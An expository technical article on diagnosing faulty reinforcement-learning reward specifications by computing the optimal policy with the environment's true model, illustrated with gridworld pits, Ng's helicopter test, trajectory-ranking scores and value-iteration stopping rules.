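# Testing a reward specification by planning with the true environment model

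## What the test establishes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer writes the reward function and hopes that the behaviour that collects the most reward will also do the task. When the trained agent does something else, the reward function may give the most reward to the wrong behaviour, or it may be fine and training may have failed to find the behaviour with the most reward. These two failures can look identical to someone watching the agent.

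Planning can help distinguish a fault in the reward specification from a fault in training. When the environment is a simulation, its rules exist as code, and a planning program can use them to compute the behaviour with the highest reward without any training. A person then judges whether that behaviour is what the designer wanted. If it is not, the fault lies in the reward or in another setting that determines which behaviour counts as best, and better training will not fix it.

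### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write as a tuple (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of possible states of the environment, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. I is the distribution over starting states, R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

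For a household cleaning robot, a state might record which room the robot is in, its remaining charge and which rooms are still dirty. The robot can move to an adjacent room, clean, or return to the dock. T specifies, for example, that cleaning uses charge and nearly always leaves the room clean. The reward might be one point per room cleaned. With γ = 0.95, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.6 of a point now.

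A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy traces out a *trajectory* of states, actions and rewards, and the *return* of that trajectory is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a policy is its expected return, averaged over any randomness in the environment and the policy. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value, and there may be several optimal policies. A *simulator* is a program that applies the transition rules to a state and an action to compute what comes next.

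The optimal policy depends on both the specification and the environment. The *specification* consists of the reward function, the discount factor, the time limit, the rule for ending an episode and the starting states. Skalse and colleagues describe a designer who cares equally about three rooms but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans the attic gets a reward of 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen gets 0, although the designer would prefer the two clean rooms. Suppose we add a battery to their example, and one charge is enough for the attic or for the other two rooms, but not for all three. The policy with the highest reward is then to clean only the attic. With a bigger battery, cleaning the whole house is also optimal, and the same reward function looks much less harmful.

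The *intended behaviour* is the set of policies or trajectories the designer would accept as doing the task. The test checks whether the optimal policy is in this set.

### Learning and planning

A learning agent starts without the transition rules and has to make do with experience. Q-learning, the algorithm most introductory courses begin with, keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

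Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and r and s′ are the reward and next state the agent has just observed. The formula uses no other information about the environment, so the agent learns nothing from states it never visits.

A planner starts with the transition rules, so it can compute the result of any action in any state, in any order, including states no agent has reached. In a small environment, it can repeatedly update the value of every state until the values stop changing, a procedure called value iteration.

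Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, ran value iteration and Q-learning on the same board while checking a browser tool for teaching students. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and has to reach the opposite corner, where it receives a reward of +10. Two cells are pits that end the episode with a reward of −10, two are walls, every ordinary step gives −0.1, and γ is 0.95. The shortest safe route takes eight steps, and value iteration puts the optimal return from the start at 6.38. After 50,000 episodes of Q-learning, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of the cells on average over ten runs. The remaining mistakes were in cells far from the start, which the agent had seldom visited, whereas a planner that sweeps the whole board updates every cell.

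### Three possible causes

Most designers judge a reward by training on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write rewards, describes the usual loop: propose a reward, train a policy, look at what it does, and revise the reward. People also do this by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they chose their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. This loop tests the reward and the learner together, so a set of weights may produce good driving either because it makes good driving optimal or because it happens to suit one algorithm and one amount of training.

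In his Stanford course slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Andrew Ng breaks down the problem using the example of an autonomous helicopter. His team builds a simulator of the helicopter, chooses a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed, here the squared distance between where the helicopter is and where it should be), and runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in the simulator to find a controller with low cost. The controller then flies much worse than a human pilot. Ng points out that the helicopter would fly well if the simulator were accurate, the algorithm minimised the cost in simulation, and minimising the cost amounted to good flying. At least one of these assumptions must be false, so the fault lies in the simulator, the algorithm, the cost function, or some combination of them.

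Ng's group considered the model a serious candidate for the source of a fault. Ng, Kim and colleagues had fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics and then used it for the learning (*Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*). When a student asked what had turned out to be wrong with the helicopter, Ng replied, "Quite often, it's actually the simulator" (transcript of Stanford University's *MachineLearning Lecture11*). In the same lecture, he warned that a person could work for six years and write a doctoral thesis on a better simulator and gain nothing if the fault was elsewhere.

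Planning can rule out two of the three possible causes of a bad result. The *true model* is the exact set of transition rules of the environment in which the agent trains, which usually means the simulator itself. If the planner uses those rules and a person judges the plan in that same simulator, a mismatch between model and environment cannot explain a bad result. The *planned optimum* is the behaviour the planner finds to have the highest return. It is an *exact solution* when a proof shows that nothing scores higher, or higher by more than a stated margin. If the plan is an exact solution, poor optimisation cannot explain the bad result either, so the cause must be the specification.

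If the planner is approximate, bad behaviour could come from the optimiser rather than the reward. If the robot is moved from the simulator to a real kitchen, errors in the model could also be the cause.

### Four outcomes

Jueng's tool lets students edit the rewards, and the edit that teaches most is to the pits. Suppose that falling into a pit pays +5 instead of costing 10. In all ten runs the learned policy ended in a pit. It is tempting to conclude that the new reward is a bad one and that the agent is exploiting it, and Jueng admits to having read the result that way at first. It is wrong, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The nearest pit is four steps from the start and the goal is eight. For a pit reward P, the discounted returns are

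- pit route: −0.1(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³P = 0.857P − 0.285
- goal route: −0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷ = 6.38

With P = 5, the pit route returns about 4.0. The reward is adequate, since the optimal policy still goes to the goal. An agent that enters the pit gets less than two thirds of the available return. Jueng attributes the agent's choice of the pit to inadequate exploration: the pit is closer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth.

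The two routes tie at P = 7.774. At P = 20 the pit route is worth 16.86, the optimal policy goes straight to the nearest pit, and the trained agent does the same in all ten runs. This time the agent has learned correctly and the specification is at fault. The two agents would look the same to an observer, since both walk into a pit.

The result depends as much on the discount factor as on the pit. The same calculation with γ = 1 gives a tie at P = 9.6, so a pit reward of 9 would be a fault under the original discount factor but harmless with γ = 1.

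Comparing the planned optimum with the trained agent gives four combinations. The table assumes the planned optimum is an exact solution in the true model.

| | Trained agent behaves as intended | Trained agent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned optimum is intended behaviour** | No fault found in this environment. Example: Jueng's grid with its default rewards. | Learning failure. The specification already favours the right behaviour and the agent has not found it. Example: pit reward of +5. |
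| **Planned optimum is unintended** | Hidden specification fault. The agent looks fine only because it never reached the bad optimum. | Specification fault. Better training will not help. Example: pit reward of +20. |

When the planner and the agent both fail, it is worth checking whether they fail in the same way, as they do in Jueng's grid. If the agent turns in circles while the optimal plan leads to the pit, there are two faults, and a new reward will fix only one.

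Programmers already use known optima to catch learning failures. PyTorch's checklist *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends trying a new algorithm on small problems with known optimal returns, such as gridworlds. That test assumes the reward is correct and checks the learner. Testing a reward specification uses the same comparison to check the reward, with a planner that is trusted to optimize it.

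In none of Jueng's experiments does the trained agent behave well when the reward's optimal policy is wrong. This combination is the easiest to miss, because the agent's behaviour shows no problem, and there is reason to think it is not rare. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning agents often settle on policies well short of the optimum, and that better optimisation then tends to change their behaviour suddenly and qualitatively. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot on which researchers have tested algorithms for years. One group's agent discovered a way of cartwheeling that beat all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which the reward and the designer's real objective rise together for a while, then the objective collapses while the reward keeps climbing. A designer who stopped training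 before the collapse would have concluded that the agent behaved as intended, but a longer run or a stronger algorithm could have changed its behaviour under the same reward. Planning lets the designer see where further optimisation leads before training that far.

Planning shows only which policy the reward ranks highest, so a correct optimum doesn't show that the reward ranks the other policies correctly. In the +5 pit example, the best policy was right, but the agent still got stuck on a bad one for which it received a fairly high reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every possible policy is allowed, including random mixtures, two reward functions that order the policies differently must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the functions is constant. So almost any reward that departs from what the designer really values will rank some worse policy above a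 better one.

### The Optimization Verification test

The idea of separating a faulty objective from a faulty optimiser is older than its use with planners. Ng (2018) named it the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft book of practical advice. He had been teaching the reinforcement learning version well before that; the topics of *Lecture 19* (2009), a recording from his course, include debugging reinforcement learning algorithms.

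Ng introduces the test with a speech recognition system that hears "I love machine learning" and writes "I love robots". The system scores candidate sentences and searches for the one with the highest score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 50,000ᴺ sentences of length N, so the search can't check them all and may miss the best one. To find out whether the search or the scoring caused the error, one computes the scores of both sentences. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring is wrong. Repeating this over a set of errors shows how many come from each cause. If 95% come from the scoring, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

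The helicopter version concerns an autorotation, a landing with the engine off. The reward R(T) gives each trajectory T a single number. A crash might get −1,000, and a safe landing some positive amount that depends on how smooth it was and how close to the chosen spot. The algorithm's landings turn out bumpier and apparently less safe than those of a human pilot. Call the pilot's trajectory T_human and the algorithm's T_out, and compare their rewards:

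- If R(T_human) > R(T_out), the reward ranks the better landing higher and the algorithm has failed to find it. Work on the algorithm.
- If R(T_human) ≤ R(T_out), the reward rates the worse landing at least as highly as the better one. Work on the reward.

In his slides, Ng checks the model before comparing the controller with the pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is the problem.

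The test needs only two trajectories and no planner. Ng stresses that the human landing need not be optimal, only better than the machine's. If the reward does not score the human landing higher, the reward is wrong, because it ranks two observed landings incorrectly. A higher score for the human landing points to a fault in the algorithm, but the reward could still be wrong, since a trajectory nobody has flown might outscore both landings and be worse than either.

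### What planning adds

Ng's comparison is possible only after someone has trained an agent, seen it misbehave, and obtained a better trajectory to compare with the agent's. Planning requires only the reward specification and the true environment model, so a designer can run the test as soon as the reward is written.

The test can avoid a considerable amount of training. In one run shown in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button, and each reward was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Nobody can tell from the 0% success rate whether the reward favored the wrong behavior or a million steps were too few. Some methods in the same comparison screen rewards before training. One of them, CARD, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and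 checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failed ones. This amounts to applying Ng's comparison to many trajectories, and it still depends on an earlier agent having produced them.

Planning can also reveal bad behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Suppose a poorly trained agent wanders around the grid with the pit at +20, bumping into walls. A person who walks to the goal gets a far higher return than this agent, so under Ng's test we would correctly blame the algorithm, but we would not discover the problem with the pit. A planner finds the pit immediately, with a return of 16.86 against 6.38 for the walk to the goal. An unintended plan like this, with a higher return than the intended behaviour it is compared with, is called a *counterexample plan*. It is about the most useful result the planning test can produce, because anyone can replay it in the simulator and add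 up the rewards.

People sometimes build something similar by hand. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. Reinforcement learning is known for odd gaits, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also scripted two policies without any learning. These reached comparable scores by hopping backwards and by rocking on the spot. This shows that the reward gives high scores to behaviour that is plainly not walking, regardless of the learner. It doesn't quite show that the optimum is bad, since a score of around 75% leaves room for a proper walk to score higher. Settling that would take a planner, or at least the return of a good walk for comparison.

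Planning with the true environment model shows what a reward's optimum looks like, but it cannot pick the best reward to train with. Singh, Lewis and Barto argued in 2009 that the best reward for a learning agent need not be the measure its designer cares about. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the designer should look for the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A is the learning procedure, A(R) the policy it produces from R, and F the designer's own measure of success. If the learner is weak, a reward with a bad optimum may still train the best agent, while a reward given only for finishing the task may have a faultless optimum but provide too little feedback to learn from. However, a reward chosen this way is only good for the learner it was chosen for, so a team that later switches to a stronger algorithm or trains for longer needs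 to know what the optimum looks like.

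## Writing down the specification and the intended behaviour before planning

Before running a planner, a designer has to write down the specification it will optimise and which plans would count as acceptable. If that specification differs from the one used in training, the planner solves a different problem, and a bad plan is no evidence against the training reward. If the intended behaviour isn't written down, the designer can easily decide after seeing an odd plan that it was acceptable all along.

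Published descriptions often omit details needed to write down the specification. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten publications, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The researchers got the missing details by writing to the other nine teams. Anyone judging a published claim may have to do the same, or read the training code.

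### Parts of the specification

Changing any part of the specification can change the optimal behaviour, even if the reward function stays the same. In Jueng's grid with a pit that gives a reward of +5, the optimal policy is to walk eight steps to the goal. With a time limit of seven steps, the agent cannot reach the goal, so the optimal policy is to go to the pit.

If there is no time limit and a fall no longer ends the episode, the agent can climb out of the pit and fall in again for another +5. Repeating this forever returns about 42.8, nearly seven times as much as walking to the goal.

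The time limit is easy to get wrong because it may differ between the task and the training runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grid called Hungry-Thirsty, with food and water in the corners, where the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The task has no end, but each episode stops after 200 steps. Near step 200, an optimal plan for the 200-step version may skip the walk to the water because the agent would have no time left to eat, while an optimal plan for the endless version would still include it.

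The discount factor can also determine whether the optimal policy ends in the pit or at the goal, as the grid showed. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting as a source of misalignment, alongside reward shaping and trial-and-error design. Nearly all the driving publications discounted future rewards to help the learning algorithm, although rewards in a drive with a definite end arguably should not be discounted. The planner should use the training discount, because the agent optimises the discounted return. A second run without discounting can show whether the discount causes the bad optimum.

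The length of a time step matters whenever the agent collects rewards per step. If a designer halves the step without changing the reward values, a penalty of −0.1 per step adds up to twice as much per second, while the reward for arriving stays the same.

Planning can miss a fault that appears only from start states the test leaves out. The cleaning robot that earns reward only for the attic may pass the test if every planned episode starts with enough charge for the whole house, even if some training episodes start with less. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can give them different returns from the start state, so planning from there cannot show which policy the reward favours.

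The planner should call the same reward code as training, not a copy rewritten from a description. Training programs may clip or rescale rewards, or add bonuses, outside the function that appears to define the reward. A simple check is to run a few recorded trajectories through both the training program and the planner and compare the rewards at each step.

The likeliest difference is reward shaping, which means extra reward that guides the agent towards behaviour the designer thinks will help. *Reward (Mis)design* found shaping in 13 of 19 driving publications. Eight of the 13 were among the ten it examined closely, and none of these eight described the shaping separately from the true reward. One kind of shaping is harmless in an endless task. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a function that gives every state a number, called its potential. Along a trajectory, almost all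 of these terms cancel. Muslimani and colleagues prove that only −Φ(s₀) remains, so trajectories with the same start state keep their order. If a time limit stops the episode after T steps, however, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

and a trajectory that happens to stop in a state with high potential gets a bonus. A planner for that task has to include the shaping.

### Ways to state the intent

The table compares five ways of stating the intended behaviour, with examples for Jueng's grid.

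| Statement of intent | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric | Share of episodes that end at the goal | How far a plan falls short, as a number | Anything the metric leaves out |
| Reference policy | The eight-step safe route | A different plan with a higher return | Whether that plan is worse or merely different |
| Acceptance rule | Reach the goal within 12 steps and avoid the pits | Every breach of the rule | Bad behaviour that the rule does not cover |
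| Ordering of example trajectories | Goal first, wandering second, pit last | Wrong rankings anywhere in the list | Trajectories outside the list |
| A person watching the plan | Someone replays the plan in the simulator | Bad behaviour nobody foresaw | Rare events and slight faults |

A task metric can be wrong in the same way as a reward. *Reward (Mis)design* considers scoring a self-driving taxi by the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but the researchers would much rather ride in the second.

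A reference policy is a baseline for the planned optimum to beat, as Ng's human pilot was for the learned controller. More than one policy can serve as a reference. Abel and colleagues accepted two in a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on every move. Both were very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent takes a safe action and relies on a slip to carry it forward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, Q-learning settled on policies slightly different from these two. The researchers concluded that the usual reward makes other policies optimal. This is plausible, but they inferred it from a learner's behaviour when they could have checked it directly with a planner.

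A program can apply an acceptance rule to thousands of plans, but some intentions concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A recorded trajectory doesn't show whether the agent could have returned, so the program also needs the true environment model to check this.

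A person watching the plan can catch faults that nobody thought to write down. If the environment is random, they should watch many runs of the same policy. If a behaviour looks suspicious but might be harmless, *Reward (Mis)design* suggests editing the trajectory as little as possible to remove it and then recalculating the return. If the return falls, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. Watching a plan may also change the designer's idea of the task. That is a legitimate reason to revise the reward, but the designer should record the new intent before planning again.

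### Ranking trajectories without a planner

Ranking examples of behaviour can expose a bad reward before anyone runs a planner. *Reward (Mis)design* compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, much as Ng's test compares two landings. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

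The other two had problems that appeared once the researchers added a third trajectory, a successful drive. Suppose a car arrives safely with probability p and crashes otherwise. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, driving and staying parked have equal expected return when p, the probability of success, is 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in six. None of the nine published rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious reward would favour driving a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but the gap for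 the others is so large that a better estimate of drunk driving would hardly change the result.

Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, or of random mixtures of trajectories, and the expected returns under the reward rank the same pairs. The score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P counts the pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q those on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal. The returns of 10, 0 and −50 come from their own example, which also includes a driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. This driver's expected return is 4, so the reward ranks the risky driver above the parked car, and most people would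 not. With one pair of six in the wrong order, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The score depends on which trajectories people rank. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including qualitatively different behaviours, and they collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, though a larger environment may need more. A reward with a bad optimum can also score highly. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, so a reward that swaps only the best two still scores 64/66, or 0.97. If a planner finds a counterexample, the designer can add it to the ranked trajectories and check later versions of the reward against it.

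Designers seem to benefit from seeing the score. In one study, 11 practitioners chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other five. Designers who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

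Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the same score to check rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway traffic. Their method doesn't need to run the environment because it learns a reward from preferences between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one. The check does require runs. For each task, the researchers took 500 trajectories from the simulator and compared their ranking under the learned reward with their ranking under a known ground-truth reward. In one of the insulin tests, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description of the objectives scored 0.27, while the reward learned by the new method from the same description scored 0.85.

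The researchers did not calculate the optimal policies for the learned rewards, because the tasks are long (5,760 steps for insulin) and have continuous states, which makes an exact optimum infeasible to compute. They also argue that a ranking tests more of the reward than its best policy does. However, their 500 trajectories came from policies being trained on the ground-truth reward. Those policies are unlikely to produce the strange behaviours that a flawed learned reward might favour, so the score could be high even if the learned reward had a serious loophole.

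### Why not use the intent as the reward?

If an agent can learn from an exact statement of the intended behaviour, the designer should use that statement as the reward and skip the test. Often, though, such a reward gives too little feedback. A reward of 1 for landing on the pad and 0 for everything else is easy to write, but an untrained lander would rarely earn it. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) note that designers tend to avoid such sparse rewards because current algorithms struggle to learn from them. Designers write denser rewards instead, and the test can show whether these still favour the intended behaviour.

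Safety penalties create a similar conflict. Under a realistic penalty for crashing, an agent that drives poorly may correctly learn to stay parked, and then it never gets the practice it needs. *Reward (Mis)design* considers this argument for lenient penalties and replies that a designer could instead start from a better driving policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. If the penalty changes during training, the planner should use the final value.

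The designer can also find a fault without the complete statement of intent that the objection assumes. People find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but they can sometimes easily see that one is worse than another, and a reward fails if even one clearly bad plan gets a higher return than a good one. A pass shows only that the test found no conflict with the intent the designer wrote down.

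### Intended behaviour that no reward can express

Abel and colleagues proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

We can adapt one of their examples to a cleaning robot that moves back and forth between the kitchen and the hall, and either mops or vacuums in each room. The owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, and doesn't mind which. Let k_m and k_v be the total discounted reward from the kitchen if the robot always mops or always vacuums there, and h_m and h_v the same for the hall. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with a return of V, then

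k_m + h_v = V and k_v + h_m = V

Adding these gives (k_m + h_m) + (k_v + h_v) = 2V. The two brackets are the returns from mopping both rooms and from vacuuming both rooms. Neither can be higher than V, so both equal V. The two policies the owner doesn't want are therefore also optimal, whatever the rewards are.

This is less damaging than it sounds. Skalse and Abate point out that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. An owner who settles for a mopped kitchen and a vacuumed hall can reward exactly that, and the planned optimum will be acceptable. The pass criterion should therefore specify whether one acceptable optimum is enough.

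A designer can also let acceptable policies have different returns, as long as they are all higher than the returns of the unacceptable ones. Suppose the owner objects only to vacuuming both rooms. By the same arithmetic, the other three policies can't all be optimal unless vacuuming both rooms is too. But if mopping earns more reward than vacuuming in each room, all three have higher returns than vacuuming both.

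In a small environment, a designer can check before planning whether a suitable reward exists. The algorithm from Abel and colleagues calculates how often each state is visited by each acceptable policy and by every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then searches for the reward that gives all acceptable policies the same return and exceeds the return of every one of these neighbours by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is zero, no suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such sets tended to grow as the policies within a set became less alike. The algorithm can also check several environments together, because a task may have a suitable reward in each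 environment but no single reward that works in all of them.

Some intended behaviours can't be specified by a reward on the existing state, even if one acceptable optimal policy is enough. Suppose the robot has only one room and the owner wants it to alternate between mopping and vacuuming. If the state doesn't record which tool the robot used last, the return from alternating is a weighted average of the returns from always mopping and always vacuuming. One of those two constant policies is therefore at least as good as alternating, whatever the reward numbers are. If the designer adds the last tool to the state, a reward of 1 for each change of tool makes alternating optimal.

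## Solving small environments exactly

A planner can solve an environment exactly if a program can list all its states and go through the list many times. To make the list, the program begins with the start states, tries every action in each listed state, and adds any new states it reaches, until there are none left to add. For each state and action, it records the possible next states with their probabilities and rewards. A state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the cleaning robot's remaining charge. If the simulator draws random numbers, the designer should take the probabilities from its code, because frequencies from sample runs only approximate the true model.

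### The Bellman update

Value iteration keeps a number V(s) for each state, usually starting from 0, and improves these numbers in rounds called sweeps. In every sweep it applies the *Bellman update* to each state:

V_new(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′) ]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then averages the results, weighted by the probability of reaching s′. The new value of s is the highest of these averages. A terminal state keeps a value of 0.

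To get a policy, the planner calculates the same averages once more from the latest values and picks the best action in each state. These choices form the *greedy policy* for those values.

### The checkpoint loop

Suppose a robot has to get from A to a goal by way of a checkpoint, B. The designer gives a reward of +1 for moving from A to B, 0 for returning from B to A, and +10 for entering the goal from B, which ends the episode. The designer wants the robot to go straight to the goal.

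However, a robot that returns to A can collect the +1 again. If it goes back and forth forever, its return from B is

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

This is 9.74 at γ = 0.95, slightly less than the 10 for entering the goal, and 49.75 at γ = 0.99. The two options tie at γ ≈ 0.951. Above that, the optimal policy is to loop forever without entering the goal. Doing one more lap before entering is better than entering immediately under the same condition, γ + 10γ² > 10, so there is no range of γ in which a few laps are best. Both discount factors are ordinary choices. Jueng's grid used 0.95, and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) used 0.99 in several experiments.

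The table shows value iteration from zero at γ = 0.99. The planner calculates each sweep entirely from the values of the previous one.

| Sweeps done | V(A) | V(B) | Worth of turning back at B | Greedy choice at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.99 | Goal |
| 2 | 10.90 | 10 | 10.79 | Turn back |
| 3 | 10.90 | 10.79 | 10.79 | Turn back |
| 4 | 11.68 | 10.79 | 11.57 | Turn back |
| 100 | 35.56 | 34.90 | 35.20 | Turn back |
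| Limit | 50.25 | 49.75 | 49.75 | Turn back |

After one sweep, the greedy policy is the intended one, so a designer who stopped there would approve a faulty reward. After two sweeps, turning back has a value of 10.79, compared with 10 for the goal, which reveals the fault. Values after n sweeps from zero account for only the next n steps, so a loop of fifty steps could go undetected for about fifty sweeps.

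Solving a small environment takes little compute, so it can be repeated at many discount factors. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, call a reward correct if its optimal policy is the one the designer wanted. They use a binary search to find the lowest discount factor at which a correct reward stays correct. A similar search upwards from 0.95 would find the switch at 0.951. They also generated about ten million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, and only 0.05% were correct.

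The loop is profitable because the rewards along the way are positive. Sowerby and colleagues had a program choose a separate reward for each state in a 60-state chain, and every reward before the goal came out negative. They point out that this keeps the agent from preferring the intermediate rewards to the goal.

### Why the sweeps converge

Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Suppose every value is within d of the optimal value. The update averages the next-state values and multiplies them by γ, so its result for each action is off by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't increase this bound, because if each number changes by at most γd, so does the largest. After n sweeps, the error is therefore at most γⁿ times the initial error. In the checkpoint loop at γ = 0.99, the error starts at 50.25, so it must be below 0.1 after 619 sweeps.

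An update is a *contraction* if it brings any two sets of values closer by a fixed factor. The Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating a contraction leads to the same answer from any starting values. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) gives the convergence proof in a form written for Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. A designer can therefore trust the method, but a mistake in the table of transitions or rewards will still give the wrong answer.

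### When to stop

Let δ be the largest change in any value during the latest sweep. The next sweeps can change a value by at most γδ, then γ²δ, and so on, which adds up to γδ/(1 − γ). No value is further than this from the optimum. The greedy policy can lose up to twice as much, because its real return may also fall short of the current values by that amount. This gives the standard stopping rule, which Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, state as follows: if

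δ < ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

then the greedy policy is within ε of optimal from every state. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.0005. The checkpoint loop needs 735 sweeps to get below it, although the policy has been right since the second.

Much code compares δ with a fixed number. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the customary approach. The guarantee then depends heavily on the discount factor γ. A threshold of 0.01 guarantees a policy within about 2 of the optimum at γ = 0.99, but only within about 20 at γ = 0.999. Judging a claim of an exact solution therefore requires both the threshold and γ.

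A loose threshold can produce the wrong policy even in a tiny environment. Littman and colleagues give an example with three states, where the agent tries to minimize its total cost. One action leads to a state that costs 1 on every step from then on. The other costs γ²/(1 − γ) immediately and nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99 the first action costs 99 in total and the second 98.01, so the second is better. However, value iteration starting from zero picks the first action for about 458 sweeps, because it has not yet added up enough of the later costs. A planner that stopped when changes fell below 0.02 would stop after about 390 sweeps with the wrong action. The greedy policy stays the same throughout those sweeps, so a policy that has stopped changing is not necessarily optimal.

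The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in practice, the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values converge. But Feinberg and Huang (2013) show in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* that the number of sweeps needed to reach an optimal policy can be arbitrarily large, even with three states, if the two best actions are nearly tied.

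Another rule can stop earlier by checking the *span* of the changes, which is the largest change minus the smallest. If every value rises by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same, so further sweeps are unnecessary. This happens, for example, when a reward includes a constant bonus for every step of an endless task. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) uses this rule, stopping when the span is at most ε(1 − γ)/γ. In the checkpoint loop this saves only 69 of the 735 sweeps, because the values of A and B rise alternately.

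Neither rule works at γ = 1, where the threshold becomes zero. In the checkpoint loop with γ = 1 and no time limit, the values go up by 1 every two sweeps and never settle. This shows that the robot can collect reward without end.

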